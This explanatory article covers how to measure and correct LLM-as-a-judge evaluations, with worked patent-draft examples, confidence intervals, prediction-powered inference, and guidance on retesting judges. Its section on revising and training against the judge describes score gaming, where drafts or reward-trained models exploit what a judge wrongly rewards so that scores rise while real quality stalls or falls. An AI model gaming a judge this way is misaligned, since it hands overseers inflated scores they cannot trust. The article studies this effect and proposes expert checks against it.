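Suppose a judge passes 700 of a company's 1,000 patent drafts. The true share of good drafts may not be 70%, because the judge passes some bad drafts and fails some good ones. To find out how often, experts grade 200 other drafts from the same source, chosen at random, and find 120 good and 80 bad. The judge passes 108 of the good drafts, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It fails 48 of the bad ones, so its specificity is 0.60. The corrected rate is then:

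true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.70 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60%

If 600 of the 1,000 drafts are good, the judge passes 540 of them and 160 of the 400 bad ones, for a total of 700.

The formula corrects the total without showing which 160 of the 700 passes are wrong, so it cannot correct a single verdict. It dates from 1978, when epidemiologists needed to estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a measure of its uncertainty:

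variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] ÷ (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n drafts, t is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity, b is the specificity, and the experts found m₁ good drafts and m₀ bad ones. In the example:

(0.00021 + 0.00048 + 0.00027) ÷ 0.25 = 0.00384

The square root is 0.062, so the 95% confidence interval is 60% plus or minus about 12 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the expert sample, so running the judge on a million more drafts would only narrow the margin to about 11 points.

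The table compares the correction with other ways of estimating the same rate.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 70% | ±3 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 60% | ±12 points |
| Experts' 200 grades alone | 60% | ±7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±6 points |

The judge's raw figure has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't include the true rate. The experts' grades alone give a narrower interval than the corrected figure, so with this judge the company would do better to ignore the judge's scores and report that the experts passed 60% of their sample.

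Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the same number of expert grades alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad work must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favorable case, where half the work is good. None of the seven judges they tested on chat comparisons was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

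### What prediction-powered inference adds

Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' grades and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on all the work − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the experts had passed only 57% of their sample, while the judge passed 66% of that sample and 70% of the 1,000 drafts. The sample was probably a little worse than the rest, so the estimate should go up. The best weight w here is about 0.48, which gives 57 + 0.48 × 4, or about 59%. The weight is larger for a better judge and near zero for a useless one, in which case the estimate stays close to the experts' figure.

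*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that with large samples this method is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests reporting the gain as an effective sample size, the number of expert grades that would give the same precision without a judge. In the example, the effective sample size is about 262, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts are worth about 62 extra expert grades. Before setting up a judge, a company can compare the judge's cost with the cost of 62 expert reviews. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the size of the expert sample.

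The older correction does have one advantage, which is that it still works when the share of good drafts changes. Suppose only 40% of the next batch is good and the judge's error rates stay the same, so it passes 60% of the batch. The correction, using the old expert sample, gives the right answer:

(0.60 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.50 = 40%

Prediction-powered inference with the same earlier sample gives 60 + 0.48 × (60 − 70), or about 55%. This method needs a new expert sample from the new batch, whereas the correction can reuse an old one, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

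### Comparing systems on average

A judge's error rates often differ from one author to another. Suppose two drafting tools each produce 60% good drafts, but tool B's bad drafts are more polished, so the judge rejects 60% of tool A's bad drafts and only 40% of tool B's. The judge passes 70% of A's drafts and 78% of B's. If the company corrects both figures with the error rates it measured on tool A, it gets 60% for A and 76% for B. The tools are equally good, so the correction has doubled a false gap from 8 points to 16.

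*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order and correcting its scores made the error larger. On difficult biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

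Prediction-powered inference with a separate expert sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at about three times the true size. The models and judges were small or older, and the questions had known answers, so the size of the error may be different for patents or essays. Its cause could well be present there too, since a judge that prefers one author's style will probably miss more of that author's mistakes.

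Comparing systems therefore requires experts to grade a random sample from each one. In the patent example, with 200 expert grades per tool, prediction-powered inference would estimate the difference between the tools with a margin of about 8 points, even if the judge were wrong about particular drafts. The margin would probably be smaller if both tools drafted the same inventions. A lead smaller than the margin would not justify switching tools.

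Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, whether the systems shared one expert sample, and what the confidence intervals cover. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a system meets a required standard. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings where earlier votes influence which systems people compare next.

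### Shortlisting and flagging

A judge that chooses 30 of 100 drafts for an attorney to read has to rank individual drafts at least roughly. Its calibration doesn't matter, because adding 3 points to every score leaves the shortlist unchanged. If scores roughly follow a bell curve and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the experts', its top 30 will include on average about 7 of the 10 drafts the experts consider best. With a correlation of 0.10, like the patent judge's on claim strength, it will include fewer than 4 on average. A random 30 would include 3.

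The test for a shortlist is how much of the best work it leaves out. Experts can estimate this by grading a random sample of all submissions, including those the judge ranked near the bottom, because they can't see what is missing by reading only the shortlist. If people and models both submitted work, the experts should also check whether good drafts by one group miss the shortlist more often.

Flagging requires a better judge because a missed defect can do harm. The judge in the worked example flags 300 of the 1,000 drafts by failing them, and 240 of those are bad. These flags would help an attorney who plans to read all 1,000 and wants to start with the drafts most likely to be bad. But leaving the other 700 unread would be dangerous, because 160 of them are bad. A stricter pass mark would catch more of these but also flag more good drafts.

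Before anyone stops reading unflagged work, the judge should be tested on at least 60 drafts, using the defect test described earlier. If it catches the defects in all 60, that suggests its true miss rate is below 5%. Even after that, experts should keep reading a few unflagged drafts each month, because new kinds of defects will not be in the test set.

### Deciding single cases

When the judge's verdict is final, every error affects someone. In the worked example, 77% of the drafts that the judge passes are good and 80% of those it fails are bad. These figures depend on the share of good drafts in the batch. If only 20% of the drafts were good, the same judge would pass 180 good drafts and 320 bad ones, so only 36% of the drafts it passed would be good.

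A judge that decides single cases should at least pass the alternative annotator test, with a small margin set in advance, on work from the same source. It should also pass the editing tests. Both kinds of error need to be rare enough for the decision, and the person affected needs to be able to have an expert review it. The evidence described earlier falls well short of these requirements for patent claims, court rulings and degree marks. It comes closer for questions with a checked answer, or for narrow criteria that experts have written.

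As a compromise, the company could let the judge decide only cases far from the pass mark and send the rest to experts. It would have to measure the judge's accuracy on those clear cases separately, because a score far from the pass mark can still be wrong. Koike-Akino and colleagues leave it to professionals to check a patent application's technical accuracy, settle its claim strategy and make the final decision to file.

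### Revising and training against the judge

Using a judge's score as a target is the most demanding use because it changes the work the judge sees. Even choosing among finished drafts makes the score exaggerate the gain. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.6 and a company picks the highest-scoring of ten drafts, that draft will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in score but only about 0.9 in quality. Revising drafts to raise their scores can exaggerate the gain more, because revision can add whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

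Koike-Akino and colleagues tested revision on drafts for nine inventions, using GPT-5.6 Sol at a low and a high level of reasoning. In one version, the drafting model received the judge's scores and criticisms before each revision, while in the other it was only told to improve the draft. The table shows the judge's average overall score out of 10.

| Reasoning | First draft | Round 4, told to improve | Round 4, with the judge's report |
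|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

With low reasoning, the score rose by 0.90 without the judge's report and by 1.28 with it, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on the report. Scores leveled off without the report but were still rising at round 4 with it. Koike-Akino and colleagues point out that low-reasoning drafts revised with the report scored almost as high as high-reasoning drafts revised without it (6.71 against 6.73), which suggests that feedback could partly replace reasoning that takes more compute.

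The same judge wrote the reports and scored the results, and no expert checked whether the gains were real. The extra 0.38 points could reflect the drafting model adding missing embodiments, or using wording that this judge scores highly. Gains in figures and disclosure are easier to believe than gains in claims, given how the judge's scores compared with the attorney's. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn against assuming that a professional would see the same improvement. An attorney could test whether the gains are real by comparing the two round-4 versions for each invention without knowing which was which, which would require only nine comparisons per reasoning level.

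In the earlier experiments by Kumar and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues, following a judge sometimes made a model's answers worse, which gives further reason for doubt.

Song and colleagues looked for the same problem in training. A reward model learns to predict which of two texts a judge would prefer, and its scores then guide the training of another model. They trained one reward model on ordinary judge preferences and a second on preferences from judges that had first written out their domain knowledge. "True quality" peaked at training step 400 and then declined with the first reward model, but did not decline before step 1,200 with the second.

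Song and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it is hard to interpret. They tested one small model, Llama 3 8B, on some of their writing tasks, and had no human grades. They do not explain how they measured true quality. If they used the knowledge-grounded judges, the comparison favored the model trained on those judges' preferences. They also report the step at which quality peaked but not how high it rose, so the second model may simply have learned more slowly.

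Testing the judge beforehand is not enough when its scores guide revision or training, because the test can only cover work that nobody had yet optimized for the judge. Experts need to grade new samples as revision or training goes on, and their grades should not be used to guide it. If the judge's scores keep rising while the experts' do not, the process should stop and return to the version the experts liked best. A second judge is a cheaper way to check for this problem, but it may share the first one's preferences.

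### Screening judges before experts are available

Experts are sometimes unavailable until late in a project. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) proposes a series of checks that can rule out bad judges before then. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues tried the checks in October 2026 on two small models that coach dental hygiene students. Five judges scored 1,200 responses on seven criteria, such as correctness and safety. Three of the judges could run on a university's own computers. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were commercial models used as a reference.

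The simplest checks were among the most useful. 8% of Qwen3.8-27B's scores were not on the scale. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of the six sets, so those scores could not separate better responses from worse ones. Thirty-five responses ran on until they hit the length limit, mostly with repeated or invented text. Any judge should mark these down, but Granite-4.2-30B scored their relevance almost as high as that of normal responses (0.98 against 0.99), and GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete than normal ones.

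DeShong and colleagues then kept a local judge if, on at least four of the seven criteria, its agreement with the two commercial judges was not detectably lower than their agreement with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B passed with six criteria each, and Granite-4.2-30B failed with one. This test is easy to pass because the commercial judges gave the same correctness score only 44% of the time. A small sample makes it easier still, since real differences are harder to detect. The researchers acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not show that two judges are equivalent, and that they chose the cutoff after seeing the results.

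The results showed no clear sign that any judge favored models from its own family. They also did not establish which of the two coaching models was better.

GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of the 400 main responses for invented claims, and was the only judge to flag 39 of them. It may have caught errors that the others missed or raised false alarms. Agreement between judges can't settle which. Only a dental hygiene expert could, and none has graded the responses. Grading disputed cases like these is a good use of scarce expert time, but the experts also need a random sample, because an error that all the judges share causes no dispute.

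Screening is therefore enough to rule out a judge or to choose which judges the experts should test, but it is not enough to support any of the uses above.

### When to test the judge again

An earlier test of the judge remains valid only while the judge, the work it scores and the work's authors stay much the same. If any of these changes, the parts of the test that need redoing depend on the change.

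| What changed | What to do | New expert grades? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge model or its prompt | Run the new judge on the work that experts have already graded | Usually not |
| Who or what writes the work | Measure the judge's error rates on the new author's work | Yes, on the new author's work |
| The kind of work | Choose suitable experts, review the rubric and repeat the full test | Yes |
| The share of good work | Correct the pass rate with the old error rates, after checking that they still hold | A few |

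Fiedler points out that replacing the judge is the easiest change to test, because the experts' grades can be reused. The change can still make a large difference. On simulated patent examinations, two judges with the same checklist differed by 28 percentage points.

A change of author is easier to overlook because the judge looks the same. Such a change made the judge fail in the battery example. Anyone relying on a judge should ask who or what wrote the drafts, since the drafts may not reveal it.

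A commercial judge can change without notice. Koike-Akino and colleagues caution that a setting such as "Extra High" reasoning is a product label, and that the company can change how it works. Rerunning the judge on a few dozen graded pieces every month would reveal a sudden shift in its scores. Having an expert grade a few new pieces chosen at random would help catch changes in the work being judged.
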